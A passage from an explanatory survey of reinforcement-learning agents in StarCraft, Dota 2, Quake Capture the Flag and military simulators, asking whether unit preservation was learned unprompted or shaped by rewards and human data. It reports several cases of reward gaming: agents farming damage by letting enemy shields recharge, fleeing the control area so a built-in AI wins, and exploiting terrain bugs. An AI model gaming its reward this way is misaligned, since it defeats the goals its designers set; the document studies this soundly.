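The environment then scales these rewards so that a perfect battle earns about 20. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter copy of the environment, SMAC divides the reward by the enemy's total health and shields plus all the available bonuses, then multiplies by 20.

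Under the default settings, none of the three rewards depends directly on what happens to the agents' own units. The code includes a penalty for losing them, but *UneVEn* (2020) explains that it applies only when the user turns off a setting called "reward_only_positive". *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives the default reward as a formula with no term for friendly units.

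The agents also share one team reward. An agent whose unit dies can no longer act, but it has no separate score to lose. It should learn to keep its unit alive only as far as this helps the team deal damage and win.

The default reward is far from win-only, however. In the battle of five marines against six, the enemy has 270 hit points, so the agents can earn at most 270 + 60 + 200 = 530 before scaling. If they kill five enemies and then lose, they still get at least 275, or 10.4 of the 20 points after scaling. Suppose one tactic wins 30 per cent of the time and otherwise kills one enemy, while another wins 20 per cent of the time and otherwise kills four. Their expected rewards are about 7.5 and 10.6, so leaving discounting aside, training favours the tactic that wins less often. A reward like this could easily teach agents to sacrifice their units too readily.

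Other projects have changed the reward, so the label "trained on SMAC" is not enough to tell whether an agent discovered unit preservation by itself. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a penalty of 5 for each friendly death and calls its settings conventional. That figure may come from the code, which gives a penalty of 5 when the penalty is on and a friendly unit counts for half as much as an enemy. *SMAC*, a guide for the DI-engine software toolkit, describes a reward that subtracts the health the agents' own side loses, but its sample configuration sets "reward_only_positive" to true.

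Some earlier work deliberately rewarded preservation. In *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018), the main reward was damage dealt minus a weighted penalty for hit points lost, so a retreat learned under it would not count as unprompted.

Samvelyan and colleagues used the default reward in all their experiments. Their agents had no human games to copy, and the researchers had turned off the game's default behavior of making idle units shoot back when attacked. Any unit preservation the agents learned was therefore unprompted. But the researchers had designed the battles to require particular tactics, which sometimes included preserving units.

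### Retreating while firing, and other learned tactics

The clearest example is a battle of three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, Zealots are so effective against Stalkers that the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating so that the enemy gives chase, firing when there is room, and retreating again.

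Kiting keeps the Stalkers alive, but the agents get no reward for the retreat itself. They have to keep kiting for most of the battle, at least 100 time steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a win 100 steps away is worth only about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Agents trained with two of the learning algorithms still won about nine battles in ten.

The table shows results for those two algorithms, VDN and QMIX, which both learn a value for the whole team's actions and divide it among the agents. The fixed rule sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then the next nearest.

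| Agents' units | Enemy units | Fixed rule, wins (%) | VDN, wins (%) | QMIX, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 0 | 91 | 87 |
| 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 43 | 94 | 85 |
| 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The battle against the Spine Crawler, a stationary defensive structure, is probably the best evidence that agents learned to pull back damaged units. The fixed rule always loses this battle, and the learned agents always win. With only one enemy, the rule can't choose the wrong target, so the agents' advantage must come from how they move or when they attack. Most obviously, the Stalkers could take turns, with one drawing fire while the other backs off to recharge its shield. But Samvelyan and colleagues don't describe the agents' moves in this battle, and they don't report baiting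 or retreating elsewhere, so this is only an inference from the win rates.

Banelings are the opposite case, because they attack by exploding, which kills them. The learned agents won most of these battles, so they presumably used their Banelings well. An agent that treated its own unit's survival as a goal would have held back. An agent can learn to explode as easily as another learns to retreat when they share a reward and there is no penalty for dying.

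In the battle of six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, the Zealots are supposed to block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings can't surround them. The Zealots at the front take the damage, which protects the army as a whole. If every unit could attack at once, each Zealot would need to be worth 24²/6² = 16 Zerglings for an even fight under the square law. If the passage forced them to fight one at a time, each Zealot would need to be worth only 24/6 = 4. In 2019 even QMIX won only 1 per cent of these battles. Later algorithms won nearly every game in most of the SMAC battles.

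Those high win rates don't show that agents understood when a unit was in danger. SMAC's battles start in much the same way each time, and a policy that receives only the number of the current time step does well in many of them. Such a policy could retreat at the right moment without detecting any damage. For this reason, *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a successor that varies the battles between games, so agents must handle situations they haven't practised.

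Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn kiting well, but not to learn a simpler battle, so kiting seems to require a little more than following a fixed schedule. This is probably because an agent can't see when its weapon will be ready to fire again and has to remember when it last fired. The finding is evidence that the agent keeps track of some of what happens in the fight, but not that it has a goal of keeping the unit alive.

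### Recharging shields and handing over control

Agents also found a way to earn SMAC's reward for damage without winning. Units of the Protoss race have shields that recharge if nobody hits them for a while. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, Mikayel Samvelyan recalled that agents with the chance to kill Protoss units instead repeatedly let the units' shields recharge and then damaged them again.

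If an enemy recovers 50 points of shield each time, for instance, four cycles earn as much as the bonus for winning. Potential-based shaping would prevent this by penalizing the agents for each point of shield an enemy regained, but the default reward has no such penalty.

*UneVEn* describes a possible related problem in the code, which takes the absolute value of the change in the enemy's health and shields. If the enemy's shields recover by 10 points in a step when nobody does any damage, the agents might receive 10 points for the recovery.

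Agents that wait for enemy shields to recharge also have a reason to keep their own units alive, since a dead unit can't shoot. They would be keeping both armies alive to raise their damage score, though an observer who saw them avoid a decisive fight might conclude that they were preserving their own army in order to win. Samvelyan's account gives no figures for how often this happened, and the designers later fixed the problem.

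Switching to a win-only reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. SMAC also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone as prohibitively hard in most of the battles.

Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents in early experiments without reward shaping seemed to be improving only because they had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle fairly competently. The designers changed the boundary rules to prevent this.

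Programmers wrote the built-in AI's rules, so any unit it saved would not be evidence of what the agents had learned. The agents had also given up control of their whole army because that was the easiest way to win. With a capable substitute available, this worked better than keeping control, although we might expect keeping control of one's forces to be useful for almost any goal.

### AlphaStar's reward and its human teachers

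DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the full game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that it ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. A player who loses every building loses the game, so the army is useful only for destroying the enemy's buildings and protecting the player's own.

AlphaStar's main reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game without discounting. It includes no reward for keeping units alive, which would make it ideal for studying unprompted subgoals if Vinyals and colleagues had not also used human games in three ways.

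Training began with behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games by roughly the top 22 per cent of players. The researchers then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. DeepMind (January 2019) wrote that the agent learned the basic strategies of human players "by imitation". The imitation included how players handle individual units, and good players routinely pull damaged units out of a fight.

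During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the network that had copied people. Suppose that network pulls back a badly damaged unit 80 per cent of the time, and the agent being trained does so only 20 per cent of the time. The size of the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is:

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

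The agent's penalty is proportional to this number, even if leaving the unit in the fight is the better choice, and is zero if the agent copies the human rate exactly. The agent can still learn to play differently when the benefit is large enough, but it will tend to keep a human habit that makes little difference to winning.

Finally, the main agents often received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues based one reward on how closely the agent's first 20 buildings and units matched the human player's, and another on how closely the two matched in which units, buildings and upgrades appeared over the whole game. Each was active a quarter of the time. These rewards encourage the agent to produce certain units, not to keep them alive, so they are a less likely source of unit preservation than the copied games and the penalty.

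AlphaStar's unit preservation therefore doesn't count as unprompted by the standard used here. DeepMind explained in October 2019 that the training league started only with agents that had learned from human games, so unit preservation by the agents AlphaStar trained against doesn't count either.

### What happened without human data

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar without some or all of the human data. They trained these versions on one map and one match-up between races, for at most 10 billion steps. The table gives each version's Elo rating, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero.

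| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| Copying human games only | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1540 |

The agent without human data was far weaker than the easiest built-in bot in the comparison. It had barely learned to win, so we would learn little about preservation as a means to winning even if we knew exactly how it treated its units.

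Reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to the agent that had copied people. Also penalising the agent for departing from human play added another 380. The penalty probably helped partly by keeping the agent from losing skills it could not easily rediscover. Vinyals and colleagues point out that an agent accustomed to ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, and is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. The penalty also makes it hard to tell whether AlphaStar's good habits came from copying people or from reinforcement learning.

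The low rating doesn't prove that StarCraft requires human data. Training stopped at 10 billion steps, and in Generals.io an agent trained from scratch with far more experience overtook one started from human games. Vinyals and colleagues also mention earlier programs that learned the full game by choosing among hand-written high-level actions. Those programs would not settle the question either, because a hand-written action for attacking or retreating may already contain the programmer's judgement about when to save a unit.

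### Telling learned preservation from copied preservation

AlphaStar ranked above 84 per cent of human players when it had only learned by copying people, and above 99.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may have come from taking better care of units. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, described AlphaStar's control as excellent and precise, but he didn't say whether it learned this by copying people or by training to win.

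Researchers could test this by measuring how often each version pulls back units with, say, less than a fifth of their health. If the copying network did this 60 per cent of the time and the final agent 85 per cent in comparable fights, reinforcement learning probably produced the difference. Researchers could attempt this comparison with the public replays of AlphaStar's online games, which include both versions. They would have to match the fights carefully, because a stronger player gets into different ones.

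The other 60 percentage points would be harder to explain. The agent first learned the habit from people, but training may have kept it because it wins games. If an agent is free to move away from human play, long training should gradually remove copied habits that lose games, so a habit that survives probably helps, or at least does little harm. The first Generals.io agent is informative because training to win made it more aggressive than the human play it had copied. A habit's survival is weaker evidence in AlphaStar, because the penalty for departing from human play can preserve a habit that no longer helps.

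A better experiment would start two training runs from the same copying network, without the penalty. One would use the normal rules, and in the other a unit's shots would get weaker as it lost health, so that a marine with 9 hit points did only a fifth of the normal damage. Saving damaged marines would then be worth much less, for the reason the two-marine example shows. If agents in the second run stopped pulling damaged marines back and agents in the first continued, training to win would be controlling the habit, even though the agents first learned it from people. If both continued equally, they would probably just be copying people.

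## Dota 2 and Capture the Flag: subgoals set by designers and subgoals set by training

AlphaStar probably took many of its habits from human players. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, did not learn from human games, but its designers built their knowledge of the game into its reward. The designers of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents chose which events to reward, and training adjusted how much each one counted.

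### The reward for OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. Players earn gold and experience, which make their heroes stronger. A hero's death doesn't end the game, but it gives the enemy gold and experience, and the team must play without that hero until it returns after a delay.

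*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game by self-play over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. Because a game lasts about 20,000 steps, the designers rewarded many events besides winning. In the table, a "team" reward goes in full to every hero on the team, and a "solo" reward only to the hero concerned.

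| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Hero dies | −1 | Solo |
| Change in the hero's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Solo |
| Change in the hero's mana (energy for spells), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | Solo |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | Solo |
| Spending a unit of gold without using the courier | 0.0006 | Solo |
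| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Landing the killing blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | Solo |
| Killing a friendly minor unit to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Solo |
| Courier, which carries items, dies | −2 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
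| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest minor units | 4 | Team |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Solo |

The designers penalized killing an enemy hero to reduce the total reward for a kill, because the killer also collects a lot of gold and experience. They chose the rewards at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and later made only minor changes.

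### What a death costs

OpenAI Five's avoidance of death can't count as unprompted, because its designers directly penalised both dying and losing health. A hero that goes from full health to death loses 3 points, 1 for dying and 2 for the lost health. It gains the same number of points by collecting 500 gold.

The health reward also favours caution when a hero is weak. If x is the fraction of health remaining, that health is worth twice this amount:

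(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

OpenAI Five's reward formula subtracted about 0.25 points when a hero lost the first quarter of a full health bar and about 0.93 when it lost the last quarter, not counting the penalty for dying. The StarCraft agents had no such formula and had to learn from damage, kills and wins that a badly hurt unit might be worth pulling back.

Three further rules change the penalty for a death. Each hero's reward is reduced by the average reward of the enemy heroes, so one team's gain is the other's loss. All rewards except the one for winning shrink by 40 per cent for every ten minutes of play, so the penalty for a death 40 minutes into the game is 13 per cent of the penalty at the start. A setting called team spirit (τ) controls how much heroes share their rewards. Each hero receives (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. The designers raised τ from 0.3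 to 1 during training.

Suppose a hero at full health can destroy an outer tower only by dying in the attempt. Destroying the tower gives every hero on the team 2.25 points, and dying carries a penalty of 3 points before rewards are shared. (This leaves out what the enemy earns from the kill and assumes the hero gets no credit for the health it regains when it respawns.) When τ, the teamwork setting, is 0.3, the dying hero's share of the penalty is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28 points, so it does slightly better by leaving the tower alone. When τ is 1, its share is 0.6 points, and the attack earns it a net 1.65 points. A hero that dies for an objective may therefore be doing exactly what the designers' reward favors, and whether the reward favors that sacrifice depends partly on τ.

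Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they point out that its guarantee does not apply. For instance, a hero keeps its reward for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold. An agent could therefore earn more of this reward by playing in a way that wins less often.

They found a small sign of such a gap while debugging. Setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version, but left its shaped reward about the same. They think training had not found this improvement because it optimised the shaped reward, which the change barely affected.

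A hand-written reward can also discourage preservation. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a project on a simple war game, gave its agents 10 points for winning and 4 for each combat unit they produced, with no penalty for losing one. An agent that loses three units and replaces them earns 12 points, more than for a win. If such an agent wastes its units, we should check whether the reward explains this before concluding that the agent failed to learn their value.

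### Risks that OpenAI Five took

No one has counted how often OpenAI Five gave up a hero for a tower or a won fight. The closest evidence comes from people who played against it. Human players are often cautious when a hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack with such a hero was worth the risk. The health formula penalised further damage most heavily when health was low, so the agent had evidently not simply learned to keep such heroes out of danger.

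It also used items and powerful abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. It put pressure on opponents when it was well ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. A good Generals.io player should similarly accept even trades when ahead and avoid them when behind. This behavior fits an agent that treats its heroes and resources as means, but the goal could be towers and gold as easily as winning. Berner and colleagues say that the shaped reward probably influenced the agent's style.

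The agents learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place and drops the Aegis when it dies. This was sensible early in training, when their heroes were far too weak to kill it. But they kept avoiding it after they had become much stronger, because an agent that never tries a fight gets no evidence that it could now win. The designers solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that some early attacks succeeded.

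In Dota 2, Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its holder dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with this item available. The agent's reward and skill began to drop as it used the item more, but it kept improving without the item. The researchers suspect that the item made rewards vary so much that the agent could not learn a reliable value function. If so, a large penalty for losing something can make it harder to learn to protect it.

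### Training OpenAI's agent on wins alone

Berner and colleagues ran one small experiment without the extra rewards. They rewarded the agent only for the game's result and raised its discount factor from about 0.9993 per step to 0.99996. With the usual setting, a win half an hour away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its value, so early in the game nearly all the incentive to stay alive has to come from the extra rewards. With the higher setting, a win 45 minutes away still counts for almost half its value.

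The team was surprised that the win-only agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat OG 254. It needed much more experience than an agent with the shaped reward to reach the same level. After watching its games, the team thought it played less effectively at the beginning of a game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

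We would expect that pattern if learning works backwards from the result, as in the skirmish example. Deaths also matter more late in the game, because stronger heroes take longer to return. If the agent learned to keep its heroes alive, it probably learned this for late fights first. But the experiment produced no figures on deaths, retreats or health, so we don't know whether the agent learned this. It would be more useful for this question to remove only the rewards for death and health, and count how often heroes die in each part of the game.

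Some evidence suggests that the full agent learned why deaths matter. Its network included an extra output trained to predict which team would win. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning dropped about five minutes in, when the human team killed several of its heroes in quick succession. It rose to 95 per cent at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three human heroes in a row. The output was trained on game results, so the link between deaths and losing does not come from the death penalty. However, the agent did not use the prediction to choose its moves, and heroes also die more often on teams that are losing for other reasons.

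### How selection adjusted rewards in Capture the Flag

OpenAI's designers had to guess how much to penalize a death. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues let training set such amounts for agents playing Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging, the game's closest equivalent to killing, makes an opponent drop any flag it is carrying and sends that opponent back to its own base after a delay.

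The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and had no human games to copy. DeepMind trained 30 of them at once, in two loops that run together:

- inner loop: each agent learns to earn more of its own internal reward;
- outer loop: agents that win more pass on their internal rewards to agents that win less.

In the inner loop, four agents of similar skill play two against two. Each agent has its own list of reward weights for 13 game events and receives the corresponding reward whenever one of them happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts its network. Winning is not one of the 13 events, so the agent receives no reward for it in this loop.

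The outer loop uses a method called population-based training. It regularly compares pairs of agents, using their results in training games to estimate which would win if each filled a whole team. If one agent is clearly weaker, it copies the stronger agent's network weights and training settings, such as the learning rate. Each copied weight or setting has a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The agent then plays 1,000 games before the outer loop can change it again, which gives the inner loop time to adapt.

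Suppose one agent gets 0.5 points for tagging an opponent and another gets 1, and the second wins far more often. The first then copies the second's network and its 1-point reward for tagging, which may change to 0.8 or 1.2. If 1.2 leads to still more wins, other agents copy it, so the reward for tagging can rise without any agent working out that tagging helps its team win.

The table lists the 13 events. The middle column shows whether the agents began with a reward or a penalty for each event, and the last column shows the points Quake itself awards, which DeepMind used for comparison agents.

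| Event | Sign at the start | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent tags the agent while it carries the flag | Penalty | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent when it has no flag | Penalty | 0 |
| Agent captures the flag | Reward | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | Reward | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | Reward | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | Reward | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | Reward | 0 |
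| Teammate returns the flag | Reward | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | Reward | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has no flag | Reward | 1 |
| Opponents capture the flag | Penalty | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | Penalty | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | Penalty | 0 |

The designers chose the events and decided which were good and which were bad. Only the sizes of the rewards and penalties were random at the start, between 0.1 and 10. A change of 20 per cent can make a penalty smaller but can't turn it into a reward, so selection could not have corrected an event that the designers had given the wrong sign.

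For this reason, an agent that avoids being tagged in this system isn't evidence of an unprompted subgoal, even though it learned without human games. The comparison agents trained on Quake's points would be better evidence. They lost no points for being tagged, but a tagged flag carrier lost its chance to earn 6 points for a capture. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report how often either kind of agent was tagged.

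### Which rewards grew and which shrank

Jaderberg and colleagues show how three of the 13 weights changed over about 450,000 games. The reward for picking up the enemy's flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled. The agents defended their home base more towards the end of training, which fits the larger penalty for enemy captures. They often followed a teammate midway through training, but later mostly stopped.

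The reward for picking up the flag probably falls because it is useful only while agents are still learning to capture flags. Once they capture flags reliably, the reward for the capture is enough, and a large extra reward for the pickup may draw them away from defence. The weights therefore depend on what an agent still has to learn as well as on how much an event helps it win.

Some of the changes may also be accidental. An agent copies a stronger agent's weights together with its network, so a weight can spread because it came with a good network, whether or not the weight itself helped. Doubling a weight through small changes alone would take about four increases of 20 per cent, but the starting weights varied so widely that much of the selection could have been among those.

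The three changes shown do not include the change in the tag penalty, which would be the most useful for studying self-preservation. If the penalty fell almost to zero, that would suggest that agents could safely ignore being tagged, or that they already avoided it for the sake of other rewards. An increase would suggest that staying in play mattered more than agents had learned from the other rewards.

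### How much the evolved rewards helped

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) compare the full agent with two simpler ones in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's post on the published version of the work. The full agent reached an Elo rating of nearly 1,600, well above strong human players. An agent trained by self-play with Quake's points as its reward levelled off below their rating, and one rewarded only for winning stayed near 500, about the level of random play.

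This comparison overstates the effect of the evolved rewards, because the full agent also trained in a population and had a network with a fast and a slow part. A cleaner comparison comes from a simpler game called fetch, in which two agents capture flags without opponents. The table gives the average number of flags per match.

| Agent | Trained on Capture the Flag | Trained on fetch |
|---|---|---|
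| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 | – |
| Population with Quake's points | 14 | – |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 | 30 |
| The same, with a fast and a slow part | 37 | 44 |

Replacing Quake's points with evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23. But Quake gives no points for seven of the 13 events, so the agents with evolved rewards also started with more information from their designers. To separate the effect of evolving the rewards from the effect of rewarding more events, we would need agents with all 13 rewards fixed at their starting values. Fetch has no opponents, so it doesn't test whether the evolved rewards made agents better at defending or at avoiding tags.

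The discount factor may be one reason DeepMind's win-only agent failed. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that the result of a game comes too rarely and too late to learn from, yet OpenAI's win-only agent learned a good deal in a much longer game. DeepMind set the discount factor to 0.99 at 15 steps per second. If the win-only agent used the same setting, as it seems to have done, a win one minute away counted for only about 0.0001 of its full value, so almost nothing before the last few seconds could have been worth learning. The outer loop avoids this problem because it compares the results of whole games without discounting them.

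### When a means becomes a reward

A hider in the hide-and-seek experiments gets no reward for locking a ramp, so if ramps stopped mattering, further training would no longer favour the habit. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agent gets its reward for a tag whether or not the tag helps its team, so tagging is not an instrumental subgoal for the agent itself. Tagging is a means to winning only in the outer loop of training, where agents with that reward win more often and others copy them.

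Similarly, evolution has made food rewarding in itself, because animals that enjoy eating tend to survive and have offspring. An animal can want food without knowing anything about survival.

OpenAI's designers used their judgement to do part of what selection did in Capture the Flag. They believed that living heroes help a team win, so they rewarded survival by penalising death. If they had set the penalty too high, the agent would have learned to be too cautious, and nothing in its training would have corrected the penalty. Selection can correct such a mistake, at least when the reward has the right sign, which is negative for dying.

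Suppose an agent can lure the defenders away from the enemy's flag. An opponent will certainly tag it, but its teammate's chance of a capture rises from 20 to 60 per cent. If the agent loses 1 point when tagged and gains 1 when a teammate captures the flag, its expected reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for luring and 0.2 for staying safe. It will learn to stay safe in the inner loop, although this is worse for the team. An agent with a tag penalty of 0.3 expects 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from luring, so it will learn to lure. If that wins more games, the smaller penalty should spread through the population.

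But this correction is slow, because it needs agents with different reward weights, enough games to tell which agents are stronger, and time for the inner loop to adapt them to new weights. Until then, training keeps strengthening whatever behavior the current weights reward, and once training ends, neither loop can change the agent.

DeepMind's post describes the internal rewards as a way for agents to generate their own goals, such as capturing a flag. This description goes further than the evidence, which fits learned habits just as well. Jaderberg and colleagues found single artificial neurons that track important facts, such as whether a teammate holds the flag, but this evidence has the same limits as the chess probes.

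The results from fetch give a rough idea of how agents behave when the rules change after training. Fetch has no opponents, so agents have no reason to defend a base or avoid tags. The full agent from Capture the Flag still collected 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for the same kind of agent trained on fetch, so most of what it had learned carried over. It may have collected fewer because it spent time guarding against absent opponents, or because it had less practice at fetching. Maps of the two agents' movements could help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that was still defending would linger near its own flag.

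## Military simulations: force preservation in the reward and outside it

Force preservation is the military term for keeping troops and equipment fit to fight. One reason commanders do this is that they may need them for a later battle. The game-playing agents lacked this reason because a simulated battle ends, and whatever the agent has left is worth nothing afterwards.

Suppose a bold plan wins 90 per cent of the time and loses four units, while a careful plan wins 80 per cent of the time and loses one. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing else should choose the bold plan. If the designers subtract a penalty c for each lost unit, the expected rewards are 0.9 − 4c and 0.8 − c, so the careful plan is better once c exceeds 1/30. Designers who want an agent to fight as if its army will be needed after the battle have to choose such a penalty, much as OpenAI chose one for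 a hero's death.

Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, write that designers can adapt an agent's rewards to make it prioritise preserving forces if a scenario calls for it. The table shows how six experiments with military agents handled force preservation, starting with those that directly penalise losing a unit.

| Scenario and simulator | What losing a unit does to the reward | Own losses |
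|---|---|---|
| Brigade attack, StarCraft II | −10 | Fewer than a human player's |
| Brigade attack, OpSim | −1, and −0.5 for damage | 0.4 units, against about 4 for a rule-based commander |
| Infantry battle, Atlatl | −100 in the game score | Only scores reported |
| Drone capture the flag | Ends a reward for each turn survived | Better survival than rule-based drones, no figures |
| Air strike on advancing tanks, RET | Forfeits the unit's reward for victory | Not reported |
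| Coastal defence, Command: Modern Operations | Ends the unit's rewards for moving and attacking | Not reported |

### One attack in two simulators

At the US Army's research laboratory, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues trained two "artificial commanders", which they describe in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). In their TigerClaw scenario, a Blue brigade must cross a wadi (a usually dry desert valley), defeat a Red force and take control of certain places.

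They first built the scenario in StarCraft II, using the game's siege tanks as armour and its marines as infantry, with altered weapons, ranges and speeds. Blue units did not even return fire unless the agent ordered it, so the game's own reflexes could not save them. StarCraft's standard score counts the value of a player's units and buildings. Goecks and colleagues replaced it with this one:

- 10 points when the Blue force crosses the wadi, and −10 when it retreats back across;
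- 10 points for each Red unit destroyed;
- −10 points for each Blue unit lost.

An even trade of units earns nothing under these rules. Retreating across the wadi to save one unit also earns nothing, because the penalty for retreating equals the penalty for losing a unit, but retreating to save two is worth 10 points.

The agent trained on 8,000 battles against a built-in StarCraft bot. In 100 test battles, it scored slightly higher on average than a human player did in only ten. It also lost fewer Blue units, though Goecks and colleagues show the losses only in a chart. The human might have cared mostly about taking ground and accepted losses that lowered the score, so the result shows little more than an agent learning to do what its designers rewarded.

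The second version used OpSim, a military planning simulator. The agent lost 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and 0.5 for each one damaged, and gained the same amounts for enemy units. At every step it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between it and its goal. A unit that waited ten kilometres from its goal for ten steps therefore lost the agent 1 point, the same as a destroyed unit, which limits how much an agent can gain by staying out of the fight.

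The baseline commander, which followed rules that military experts had written from doctrine, lost about 4 Blue units and destroyed 5.4 Red ones. The learning agent lost an average of 0.4 Blue units and destroyed 8.4 Red ones in 100 test runs. It destroyed 21 Red units for each Blue unit lost, compared with 1.35 for the baseline.

It achieved this by fighting only with its most lethal units, the companies with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable units away from the enemy. The designers had penalized losses, but equally for every type of unit, and the reward had no term for holding vulnerable units back. The agent had to learn that doing so was a good way to avoid the penalty while still destroying the enemy.

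The size of the penalty is less clear than it appears from the list of rewards. Blue's average reward in the tested version was 195, yet 8.4 kills at 1.5 points each come to less than 13. Perhaps the agent received some rewards again at every step while a unit remained damaged or destroyed, or perhaps the total adds up the rewards of many units. If the agent lost points for a destroyed unit at every later step, losing a unit early would reduce its total far more than losing it near the end, and the agent would have had a strong reason to be careful from the start.

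Goecks and colleagues compare the OpSim commanders by casualties, not by how often each one took its objective. The rule-based commander may have lost more units partly because it kept advancing on the objective. Simulator flaws can also keep casualties down. In early experiments, an agent discovered that armoured units could cross terrain meant to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues warn that such tricks are often found only when someone examines the trained agent closely.

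They also mention an earlier experiment by Boron and Darken, in which agents attacked a stationary defender. Changing the discount factor led the agents to follow different principles of war, such as massing their forces. It would presumably affect losses too. By Lanchester's square law, ten attackers who arrive together beat eight equally strong defenders, but if they arrive in two successive waves of five, all ten die. An agent that discounts the future heavily has less reason to wait for the second five.

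### What a unit is worth in Atlatl

The Naval Postgraduate School's agents play Atlatl, a deliberately simple war game on a hexagonal grid. *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black's (2024) doctoral dissertation, explains that every unit starts with 100 strength points, and each point of damage counts for the side that inflicts it and against the side that suffers it. When a unit falls below 50 points, the game removes it and adds its remaining strength to the enemy's score.

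Losing a unit always lowers the score by 100 points, but most of that loss can come from a single hit. Damage that takes a unit from 100 to 51 strength lowers the score by 49 points, and two more points of damage lower it by the other 51. An agent that plays for the score should become much more protective of a unit as its strength nears 50.

The side that controls a city also earns points, 24 per phase if the board has only one city. Taking that city from Red is worth 48 points a phase to Blue, because Red also stops earning its 24. Sacrificing a healthy unit to take the city therefore raises Blue's overall score if Blue can then hold it for three phases.

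Black trained his agents on a reward derived from this score:

reward = max(change in score, 0) × current strength / original strength

Strength here refers to the agent's own force. Damage shrinks everything the agent earns later, but because of the max, the agent loses no points when the damage occurs. Suppose a force of four healthy units loses one, leaving it at three quarters strength. If it would otherwise have earned another 480 points, it loses 120 of them. If it would have earned only 48 more, it loses 12. An agent trained this way therefore has much more reason to protect its units early than late.

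That reason to avoid losses would disappear on the last turn. Black added a bonus of 25 at the end of the game, which discourages agents from moving into enemy range on that turn, presumably because losses reduce this bonus too. He wanted the agent to preserve its force as well as score, so he designed the reward to produce careful play.

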